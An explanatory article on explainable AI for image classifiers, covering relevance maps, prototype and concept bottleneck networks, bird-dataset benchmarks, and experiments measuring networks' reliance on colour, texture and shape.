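# Relevance maps for colour, shape and other visual factors in image classifiers

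## What a relevance map shows and what it leaves out

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of 200 bird species. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they have learned in millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons for a decision. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods that trace a decision back to the image. The most common result is a relevance map, which gives each pixel a share of the classifier's output and is usually shown as a heatmap.

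Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "northern cardinal" and the heatmap highlights the bird's head. A male cardinal's head is red, with a pointed crest, a black mask around the bill and short, smooth feathers, and the map could look the same whichever of these features the classifier relied on. A classifier that relies on red will tend to miss female cardinals, which are mostly brown, but one that relies on the crest will not, because females have it too. Factor-based explanations help distinguish these cases by dividing the evidence at a part of the object among kinds of visual property, such as colour, texture and shape.

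### Scores, layers and channels

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Raw scores can be positive or negative, and a last step converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Relevance methods generally start from the raw score of a single class.

A network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. A typical layer in an image network runs the same set of detectors at every position of a coarse grid over the image. Each detector is called a channel, and the number it produces at one position is called an activation, which is high where the detector's pattern is present and low elsewhere. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the layer as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. Early layers mostly detect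 edges, and later ones detect larger shapes and object parts. One network in that article has several channels that respond to floppy ears, each to a slightly different droop.

The bird classifier in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid with up to 512 channels at each position. This gives up to 25,088 activations, and the decision depends on all of them.

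### Relevance and its conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined the relevance of a pixel as its local contribution to the score. If *f*(*x*) is the score of image *x*, the relevances of its *n* pixels should add up to it, at least approximately:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ

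A positive value means that the pixel counted for the class, and a negative value means that it counted against it. The method computes these values by distributing the whole output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. At each step, it splits a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The total must stay the same at every layer, which is called the conservation property, so the values in a region of the heatmap add up to that region's share of the score. For example, if the score is 10 and the head's pixels sum to 5, the method has attributed half of the score to the head.

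Conservation alone guarantees very little, as Bach and colleagues point out, because many different maps conserve the same score and some of them make no sense. Suppose a score of 4 consists of +6 from a red patch and −2 from a brown one. One rule could divide the 4 points by the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, which gives 3 to the red patch and 1 to the brown. Another could leave the contributions at +6 and −2. Both maps sum to 4, but under the first rule the brown patch appears to support the class when it actually lowered the score. Many popular heatmaps do not conserve the score at all. A gradient map, for example, records how strongly the score would react to a small change in each pixel, and these sensitivities need not add up to the score.

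Even a sensible map that conserves relevance discards information. Each channel has its own relevance at each position of a layer, and an ordinary map adds these values together. If a channel for red has a relevance of 3 at the head, a channel for crests has 2 and a channel for stripes has −1, the map shows only the sum, 4. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* identifies this addition as the step at which the viewer loses track of which channels mattered. Adding over positions instead gives a total for each channel but loses the location. Keeping both channels and positions solves only part of the problem, because channels are unlabelled and a single channel may respond to a colour and a shape together.

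### What a full explanation would contain

To describe what a relevance map leaves out, we distinguish parts, factors and attributes. A *part* is a region of an object that one can name or find again across images, such as the head or the wing. A *factor* is a kind of visual property. The usual four factors are colour, texture (a repeated surface pattern or fine surface detail), coarse shape (the outline and overall layout of the object) and fine shape (contours and small forms within a part). An *attribute* is the value of a factor at a particular part, such as "red wing" or "curved bill".

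*Concept* is the loosest of the four terms and covers any unit that a method uses to explain a model, whether an attribute, a channel or a particular combination of channels. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1 indicating how far the concept is present. Under this definition, a concept need not be visible to a person or be confined to one place.

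In these terms, a complete factor-based explanation of the cardinal would be a table listing each attribute and its relevance. The figures here are invented and assume a score of 10.

| Part | Colour | Texture | Coarse shape | Fine shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | red: +2.4 | smooth feathers: +0.2 | pointed crest: +2.0 | edge of black mask: +0.4 | +5.0 |
| Wing | dull red: +1.5 | faint streaks: −0.5 | short, rounded: +0.3 | feather edges: +0.2 | +1.5 |
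| Bill | orange-red: +1.1 | plain surface: 0.0 | short, thick: +1.2 | curved upper edge: +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Total | +5.0 | −0.3 | +3.5 | +0.8 | +9.0 |

The remaining point comes from the tail, the breast and the background. An ordinary relevance map gives only the right-hand column. Removing colour from whole photographs gives some information about the bottom row. Factor-based methods try to fill in the twelve cells in the middle. A *factor map* shows one column of these cells. It is a relevance map restricted to the evidence from one factor, such as colour.

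The table simplifies what happens in a real network. Coarse shape is partly a property of the whole bird, so dividing it among head, wing and bill is somewhat artificial. Factors can also work in combination. If red matters only when it appears on a crest, the credit belongs to the pair, and any split between the two cells is a convention.

Kůr and colleagues measure how badly such a list of contributions fails by comparing the model's actual output with a baseline plus the sum of the concept contributions. They show that the gap is at most the sum of two errors. One arises when the concepts do not capture everything in the network's internal layer that the output depends on. The other arises when the concepts' effects do not add, as with the red crest, and it is zero if the score is a linear function of the concepts.

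### Two models with explanations built in

Much of the work on factors builds on two designs that make the explanation part of the classifier. One is the prototype network, and its standard example is ProtoPNet, the bird classifier by Chen and colleagues. A prototype is a learned example patch, which ProtoPNet stores as a list of activations at a single grid position, one per channel. Training adjusts these lists, then replaces each with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that a person can look at it. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species.

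Given a new photograph, ProtoPNet measures the distance between a prototype and the activations at each of the 49 grid positions, and converts it into a similarity score that rises as the distance shrinks. It keeps the best match for each prototype, which the user sees as two patches side by side with their similarity score. The score for the species is a weighted sum of these best similarity scores. On one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head prototype for that species scored 3.954, compared with 1.447 for the head prototype of a Brewer's sparrow.

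The similarity score doesn't show which shared features produced it, because a single distance over all the channels combines everything the patches have in common. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) show a prototype of a white pelican and ask whether it stands for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. In another example, ProtoPNet gave a high similarity score to two patches of different colours. The prototype came from a spotted catbird, which is greenish, so a person would probably have looked for green, but the researchers' analysis traced the match mainly to the dotted texture.

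Showing more examples helps somewhat. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attach several training patches to each prototype, so a user can notice, for instance, that all of them are the same shade of blue. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) object that each patch still contains colour, shape and texture together. Their network scores colour separately, so it can show that a head matches a prototype in shape and texture but differs in colour.

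The other design is the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived for modern networks. It computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the image *x* into scores for named attributes and *f* turns those scores into a class without any other access to the image. For birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer as *f*. Each attribute therefore adds its score times a learned weight to the score of a species, and these contributions plus a constant sum exactly to the total. A user can also correct a wrong attribute score and see how the prediction changes. The best version was modestly less accurate than an ordinary network, misclassifying 19.9% of the test birds against 17.5%.

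A prototype has a location but doesn't name a factor. Attribute scores do, but the formula *f*(*g*(*x*)) does not force the score for "red wing" to depend on the wing. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) gives the example of a throat-colour score that depends on a patch of wing, which works well enough in training because a species' throat and wing colours go together.

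### Why the research uses birds

Both designs became known for their results on the same photographs. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species from the photo site Flickr and paid online workers to label them. The dataset, CUB for short, marks the position and visibility of 15 parts in each picture. It also records 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; belly colour alone has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, in nearly the same terms as the table above. Ramachandram counts 293 attributes that belong to a named part, most often the tail (40) or the wing (39), and 19 that describe the size and shape of the whole bird.

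Birds also suit the problem because all species have the same parts, so "wing" means the same thing in every picture, while many species differ only in a detail such as throat colour. Wah and colleagues noted that most attribute datasets of the time had no part locations. Few other datasets offer class labels, attributes and part positions together. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) call CUB the standard visual benchmark for concept bottleneck models in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, although they also find its attribute labels noisy.

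Results on CUB need some care because Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its test pictures may overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which researchers pretrain most of these networks. A more basic limit is that CUB's labels describe only what is in the photograph. Researchers can use them to check that a wing is red and where the wing is, but not whether a given network used the red.

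### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network used, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but it applies directly to image classifiers too. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. Human approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

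A heatmap that highlights a bird's head can look right because birdwatchers look at heads, whether or not the classifier used the head. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reviews earlier experiments in which some heatmaps barely depended on the network's learned parameters and others ranked the importance of pixels hardly better than chance.

Overlap between a heatmap and the region an expert would mark does not show that the classifier relies on that region. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a set of brain scans in which the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A classifier could use those cues even if its heatmap highlighted the tumour.

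A post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training, works on almost any existing network but may misdescribe it. Building the explanation into the network does not necessarily solve this problem. Chen and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet has an advantage because the similarity scores it shows are the numbers it classifies with. It does use those scores, but a score does not necessarily reflect the image patch displayed with it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other, and recent evidence supports them.

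Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested part- and prototype-based classifiers built on vision transformers, networks in which every patch of the image exchanges information with every other. In one example, they painted over a part with the image's mean colour, and an existing model still assigned that part 99% of its original evidence, because the evidence had come from the rest of the picture. When they made the networks process each explained region on its own, ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB fell by 40 percentage points. Their own model computes each term of the score from only one part or a pair of parts, so no term can include evidence from other regions, but it still does not separate a part's colour from its shape.

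Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. For a factor-based explanation, we can test this by removing a factor. If the red of the cardinal's head supplied 2.4 points and the factors' effects add, then removing only the red should lower the score by roughly that much. But it is hard to remove only the red, because turning a red head grey can also weaken the edge between the head and its black mask, which counts as fine shape.

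## Measuring reliance on colour, texture, coarse shape and fine shape

No image change removes one factor cleanly, so researchers look for changes that damage one factor much more than the others, which is usually called suppression. They then define the factor by the change. For example, they define colour as whatever greyscale conversion removes, and measure a network's reliance on colour by how many more mistakes it makes on greyscale images.

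Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, chose ways to suppress all four factors and tested them on both people and networks. Their title contradicts a well-known 2018 paper, and researchers were still debating the question in 2026. Part of the disagreement is about networks, but much of it is about definitions, and any factor map that credits points to "texture" relies on one of those definitions.

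### One image change per factor

Greyscale conversion removes colour by keeping only the brightness of each pixel. Burgert and colleagues also use channel shuffling, which swaps the red, green and blue values throughout the picture, so a red cardinal may come out blue.

For texture, they use a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving most weight to those of a similar colour. For example, the small feathers on a cardinal's head blend into a smooth red area, while the border between the red head and the black mask stays fairly sharp. Their alternative is Gaussian blur, which averages nearby pixels regardless of colour and so softens the border too.

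To remove shape, Burgert and colleagues cut the picture into a square grid and put the tiles back in random order, a method known as patch shuffling. On a 3 by 3 grid, the tiles of a picture 224 pixels wide are about 75 pixels across. Many object parts fit inside one tile, so shuffling leaves them intact but changes their arrangement, which the researchers count as removing coarse shape. On a 6 by 6 grid, the tiles are about 37 pixels across and the cuts run through the parts, which they count as removing fine shape. Patch rotation, a slightly gentler variant, turns each tile in place, so contours no longer meet at the tile borders.

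The tile size therefore separates coarse shape from fine shape, and what each term covers depends on how large the object appears in the image. In a close-up, a bird's head may fill a whole tile of the 3 by 3 grid. In a distant shot, the entire bird may fit into one tile, and shuffling the tiles then leaves its outline intact.

### How cleanly the changes work

Burgert and colleagues compared 800 ImageNet photographs before and after each change. They measured texture by how much brightness varies within small windows and by how much of the image's energy lies in fine detail. If φ(*x*) is one of these quantities for the original image and φ(*x̂*) is the same quantity after the change, the share of texture kept is

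min(1, φ(*x̂*) / φ(*x*))

Shape was measured by comparing the edges at each position in the two images. The table gives the average of the two measures for each factor.

| Change | Texture kept | Shape kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur (a plain average) | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

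The bilateral filter offers the best compromise of the smoothing methods, but it removes only about half of the texture, whereas shuffling removes more than four fifths of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling is the stronger treatment.

The shape measures are also sensitive to position. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), moving a picture five pixels to the side substantially lowered both measures, although the object was as recognisable as before. A value of 0.18 therefore shows that the edges have moved, as they must when tiles are shuffled, but it doesn't measure how much of the shape a viewer could still make out. The perfect texture score of 1.00 is also less informative than it looks, because the formula is capped at 1 and cannot register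 any detail that shuffling adds, such as the new edges where unrelated tiles meet.

### The cue-conflict experiment

In the 2010s, the common explanation was that image classifiers combine edges into shapes such as wheels, and then combine those shapes into whole objects such as cars. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested a rival explanation, that the networks mostly recognise surface patterns. Earlier results had hinted at this. For example, a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an object's outline, still had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70% of the time.

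Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck. For the elephant-skinned cat, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer, and the shape bias is

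shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. It was 95.9% for people and between 17.2% and 42.9% for four convolutional neural networks (CNNs). ResNet50, a popular 50-layer CNN, had a shape bias of 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture, and their test became the standard way to measure this bias.

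Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the design. First, style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour as well as texture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem, since their "bottle texture" consists of many small bottles side by side, each with an intact bottle shape. Second, the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape is only where the object is, so a network that adds up local evidence receives much more evidence of texture than of shape. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

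Good evidence supports the objection about the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background and kept it on the object. Across 86 networks, the measured shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as special training against texture raises it on the original images. The networks themselves had not changed, so a fair part of the measured "texture bias" came from the test images.

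Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. People asked to name both cues in each image got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The human preference for shape may therefore be partly due to the textures being hard to recognise. When CNNs could predict any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The shape bias hides such failures because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues note that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

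### What people and networks lose

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories and prepared five versions of each photograph: the original, one without colour, one with reduced texture, and two with shuffled tiles. Each of the 20 participants saw a given photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose a category from an alphabetical list of names without icons or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images. The originals were easy for people (97% correct) and for all the networks (95% for the standard ResNet50). The table shows how much of that accuracy people and each network kept on the altered versions.

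| | Colour removed | Texture reduced | Coarse shape removed | Fine shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 92% | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 95% | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 97% | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 86% | 76% | 80% | 22% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 98% | 92% | 93% | 64% |
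| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned pictures | 98% | 95% | 96% | 76% |

On these figures, the standard ResNet50 depends heavily on fine shape but not on texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the cue-conflict experiment may have measured this dependence on fine shape, because the repainted images contain small contours along with the texture. People also lose the most from the 6 by 6 grid, though far less than the older networks do. The two rows for ResNet50 have the same architecture, so the improvement from 28% to 62% comes from the training recipe. Newer training doesn't guarantee a high figure, however, since MobileNetV3 also had a long modern training schedule and kept only 22%.

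The 28% reflects the loss of both coarse and fine shape, because a 6 by 6 shuffle destroys the parts as well as their arrangement. The scoring was also strict, counting an answer only if the network gave the right category a probability above one half. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable category instead, the figure rose to 36%, with 84% for texture and 88% for coarse shape. The order stayed nearly the same, but the gap shrank a little.

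A network can prefer texture when cues conflict and still rely more on shape in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. Experiments with conflicting cues and experiments on ordinary photographs therefore measure different things, and later work has started to distinguish them. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, interprets a high cue-conflict score only as a shift in preference and uses patch shuffling as a complementary test.

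### Differences between classes and kinds of image

Sixteen categories such as bird, boat and oven are easy to tell apart by shape, so Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Many of these classes, such as dog breeds, differ only in detail. The average class kept 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% without fine shape. Fine shape mattered more than texture in 88.0% of the classes and more than colour in 94.2%, and texture mattered more than colour in 77.6%.

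Most of the exceptions make sense. Corn, zebras, stone walls, spider's webs and guacamole depended unusually little on fine shape, and a small tile of any of these looks much like the whole. Bath towels, stingrays and Chesapeake Bay retrievers depended unusually heavily on texture. The classes that depended most on colour are more puzzling, because they include ladles, chains and coffeepots.

The ranking also changes with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on each of fifteen datasets, five each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Fine shape dominated only in the everyday photographs. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, which is plausible for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was the network trained on chest X-rays, which are greyscale. Reducing texture hurt the medical networks trained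 on tissue and blood cells but hardly affected those trained on retinas and skin. The satellite networks depended most on texture, presumably because fields and housing estates look like patterns from above, and they also lost accuracy without colour. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the satellite networks' losses from removing texture or colour by up to 20%, so a network's reliance on each feature depends partly on its earlier training.

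The fifteen datasets did not include the bird dataset CUB. The closest were a set of 102 kinds of flower and a set of cat and dog breeds, which both followed the everyday pattern once the network had trained on ImageNet. A network trained only on the flowers kept comparatively high accuracy even under heavy shuffling, probably because it relied on texture and colour. Bird classifiers may not have the same profile as the networks in the table.

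### Whether the losses measure reliance

Burgert and colleagues chose the 16-category photographs mainly by taking those a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. A classifier can lose some of the evidence in such a photograph and still give the same answer, so the selection probably makes the effect of every suppression look smaller than it is. It could also favour photographs with especially clear shapes. I don't think this explains the main result, because the test on all 1,000 classes did not use the selection and gave the same order.

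The false edges are a bigger problem. As a control, Burgert and colleagues shuffled a picture, copied the thin lines along the tile borders, and laid them over the unshuffled picture. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 kept 54% of its accuracy with only the lines added and 7% with the tiles shuffled. They correctly conclude that false edges alone do not explain the loss, but the lines alone caused about half of it. For the ResNet50 with newer training, the figures were 55% and 34%, so the lines caused about two thirds of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines but only 35% with shuffled tiles. Since the lines also interrupt some real contours, the control can't completely separate the effect of false edges from that of broken contours.

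A network may also fail on a shuffled picture because it has never seen anything like it, a problem for every test that alters images. This complicates the comparison between older and newer training. The newer ResNet50 trained partly on pictures with a rectangle pasted in from another photograph, which creates false straight edges, as shuffling does. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may have affected their results. Some of the rise from 28% to 62% could therefore come from practice with patchwork images rather than from broader use of the evidence.

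Jiang and colleagues address the unequal strength of the treatments directly. They argue that one can compare the losses from two suppressions only if both destroy the same amount of information about the category. To estimate that amount, they describe every image by a fixed list of hand-designed measurements and compute the separability *J* of the categories, which is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. Their index of damage is

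1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images)

The index is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before, and it approaches 1 as they merge. They then compared Gaussian blur, which removes texture, with a smooth warping of the picture, which distorts shape, at settings where the index was equal. All five CNNs tested lost more accuracy under blur, which would mean the networks rely more on texture after all.

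This reply shows that the ranking of texture and shape depends on how one matches the treatments, but it changes the treatments as well as the matching. Gaussian blur keeps only 0.66 of the shape measure, against 0.80 for the bilateral filter, and it destroys mainly fine contours. Warping bends an outline but leaves a beak or an eye recognisable, so it mainly tests coarse shape. The loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may thus include much of what Burgert and colleagues call fine shape. On that reading, both results show that CNNs depend on small details more than on the overall layout, and the disagreement is about whether to call those details texture or shape. Another weakness is in the measurements behind the index. Jiang and colleagues fit it on 800 images with up to 512 dimensions for each, which probably exaggerates how separable the original categories were.

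Kim and colleagues instead built new test images with a single cue each. Their shape images are white contours on black, and their texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognise some of the 20 categories mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and others mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A network's score is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct class among all its predictions, so a correct class in second place earns 0.5. By this measure, the texture preference of a ResNet50 was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test.

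They used the same approach to examine Burgert and colleagues' suppression measure. They expected four families of training methods to increase the preference for shape and a fifth to make no difference. Their own measure matched all five expectations, but the suppression measure did not. How much this counts against the suppression measure depends on whether the expectations are right, and at least some are doubtful.

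### Training networks to use shape

Geirhos and colleagues also tried to remove the texture bias they had found. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet50 on the result. Compared with training on ordinary photographs, this raised shape bias from 22% to 81% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. A network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones reached 76.7% accuracy.

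A high shape bias can come from better use of shape or from worse use of texture, and the score does not distinguish the two. The clearest example is adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. In Kim and colleagues' tables, a strong version of it raised the cue-conflict shape bias of a ResNet50 from 0.22 to 0.74, but lowered the network's score for recognising pure contours from 0.56 to 0.43. By contrast, training on repainted and ordinary photographs together raised the contour score to 0.73.

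However, those contours contain fine shape as well as coarse shape. Doshi and colleagues isolated coarse shape with visual anagrams, pairs of generated pictures made from the same 16 tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The two pictures differ only in how the tiles are arranged, and a network scores a point only if it recognises both animals. Guessing succeeds on about 1% of pairs. A standard ResNet50 scored 17%, and neither training on repainted images nor adversarial training helped much. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while one trained on captioned pictures, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, scored 78%.

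The anagrams also help to interpret the suppression results. A standard ResNet50 is poor at using the arrangement of parts, so it loses little accuracy when shuffling destroys it. But people lose even less from the 3 by 3 shuffle, although they are at least as good at the anagrams as nearly all the networks. They can evidently use coarse shape and also manage without it when the parts are visible. A small loss under suppression therefore shows that the other factors were sufficient, not that the network ignored the missing one.

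The strongest shape bias so far comes from training that imitates the development of human sight. Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used measurements of how sight develops up to the age of 25 to design a training schedule in which degraded pictures gradually become sharper, richer in contrast and more colourful. On a set of 1.5 million photographs, this schedule raised the shape bias of a ResNet50 from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. The mildest version was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%), while a middle version with a shape bias of 0.83 was about four points less accurate.

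Earlier work of this kind concentrated on blur, but Lu and colleagues found that contrast matters most. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73 and blur alone 0.41, compared with 0.85 for all three factors together. Their explanation is that strong contrasts mostly belong to an object's overall structure and faint ones to its texture, so a network that cannot yet detect faint contrasts has to begin with structure. Showing the same degraded pictures in random order had less effect.

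These shape-bias figures come from the cue-conflict images and share their flaws, but Lu and colleagues also used a test less affected by those flaws, with scenes whose elements together form a large abstract shape. The network with the strongest infant-like training recognised 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet50 and 14% for one trained on repainted photographs. This is better evidence that the training really increases reliance on coarse shape, although the mildest version, which did not reduce accuracy, reached only 16%.

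### From a dataset to one part of one image

Even a perfect suppression test would not fill in the previous section's table for the cardinal, because its result is an average over many pictures. For example, a standard ResNet50 keeps 92% of its accuracy on greyscale pictures, averaged over 16 categories, but it could still depend entirely on red for the few pictures whose classification changed.

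Accuracy also misses any change in score that doesn't change the network's answer. In the invented example, colour supplied 5 of the cardinal's 10 points. If the cardinal kept the other 5 in greyscale and the next-best species scored 4, the network would still answer "cardinal", and the test would show no reliance on colour. Recording the score would fix this, but changing the whole picture would still combine the effects of different parts. Texture counted +0.2 at the head and −0.5 at the wing, so smoothing both would raise the score by 0.3 and hide the positive contribution from the head's texture.

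Researchers can limit some of the changes to a single part, for instance by turning only the head grey. They cannot do this with coarse shape, because the outline belongs to the whole bird and moving the head also disturbs the neck. A prototype network partly solves this problem, because its similarity score refers to one patch and researchers can track that score while they change the picture.

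## Scoring factors by changing one at a time

Nauta and colleagues were apparently the first to use prototypes in this way. They take a trained ProtoPNet, change one visual property of a photograph, run the network again and measure how much the similarity between a prototype and its matching patch falls. If the similarity falls sharply when a bird's hue changes, the match depended on hue, but if it barely changes, the network probably matched the patches for some other reason.

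Comparing the two patches by eye is a poor substitute for this test. *HIVE* (2021), a set of human studies with nearly 1,000 participants, found a gap between people's judgements of patch similarity and the similarity scores of prototype networks.

### Five changes to the photograph

Nauta and colleagues chose five properties from research on human vision and chart design. Two of them, hue and saturation, are aspects of colour. Hue separates red from blue, and saturation separates a vivid red from a greyish one.

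| Property | Change |
|---|---|
| Hue | Shift every pixel around the colour circle, so that a blue bird turns purple |
| Saturation | Blend the photograph with its greyscale version |
| Contrast | Blend the photograph with a uniform grey of the same average brightness |
| Shape | Displace the pixels along sine waves, so that contours bend |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail with a denoising filter |

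The warp bends both the bird's outline and the small contours inside a patch, so the shape score doesn't separate coarse shape from fine shape.

Nauta and colleagues left out size, position and angle because CNNs are supposed to be largely insensitive to them. They left out overall brightness because people recognise objects in both bright and dim light, but that is an argument about people rather than classifiers. Without brightness, the method has no direct test for black and white, which matter a great deal in identifying birds, because a hue shift does not change pure white, grey or black pixels.

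This is a problem in one of their examples. Two of the four white pelican prototypes they show have a high hue score. They consider this reasonable because the bird is white, but shifting the hue cannot have changed the white. The effect more likely came from the orange beak or a slight tint in the photograph.

### From a distance to a score

ProtoPNet computes its similarity score from *d*, the squared distance between a prototype and the activations at the best-matching grid position:

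*g* = log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the match is perfect.

Nauta and colleagues then feed the altered photograph to the network and read off the distance at the same position. If they let ProtoPNet search the grid again, the best match for a head prototype might move to the breast after a hue change, and they would be comparing two different parts. With ĝ as the similarity after the change, the local score of the altered property is

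φ = *g* − ĝ

Suppose ε is 0.0001 and a cardinal's head lies at a distance of 0.10 from a head prototype. The distances in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Version of the photograph | Distance *d* | Similarity | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 2.40 | |
| Hue shifted | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.30 for hue |
| Shape warped | 0.15 | 2.04 | 0.36 for shape |

The match depends more on hue than on shape, at least for changes of this size. A score is negative if the change brings the patch closer to the prototype.

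Because of the logarithm, the scores are not proportional to the changes in distance. The hue change added eight times as much distance as the warp (0.40 against 0.05), but its score is only 3.6 times as large. The starting distance matters even more. If the head had started at a distance of 1.00, the same increase of 0.40 would have lowered the similarity by only 0.15 instead of 1.30. The logarithm does not change the order of the factors for a given patch and prototype, because a larger distance always means a lower similarity. Comparing the hue scores of two different patches is less reliable, since the patch that starts closer to its prototype will tend to have the larger score.

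A local score explains one match in one photograph. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the local scores over all training photographs. Many of these photographs do not contain the feature at all, and altering them changes little, so a plain average would make every property look unimportant. They therefore weight each photograph *k* by its original similarity to the prototype:

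φ(global) = (φ₁*g*₁ + φ₂*g*₂ + …) / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + …)

For example, if three photographs have similarities of 2.4, 2.0 and 0.2 and hue scores of 1.3, 1.0 and 0, the plain average of the hue scores is 0.77 and the average weighted by similarity is 1.11.

On a real dataset, the weights may not favour strong matches enough. CUB has about 30 training photographs of each species and nearly 6,000 in total. Suppose that the 30 photographs of the right species each have a similarity of 2.4 and a hue score of 1.3, while all the others have a similarity of 0.4 and a hue score of 0.02. The weighted average is then only 0.06, because the weak matches outnumber the strong ones by about 200 to one. Global scores can still show that one prototype depends more on hue than another, but they may greatly understate how much hue matters in the images that match the prototype well.

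### Whether the scores are comparable

A hue score of 1.30 and a shape score of 0.36 are hard to compare if the hue change was drastic and the warp was slight. Nauta and colleagues therefore tuned all five changes to alter the network's activations by the same amount on average. For each training photograph, they summed the absolute differences between the activations before and after a change, and they adjusted the settings until the average difference was 0.0002 for every property. They chose this target by experiment so that a person could clearly see each change but the network's activations stayed close to those for the original photographs, which limits the problem of unfamiliar images.

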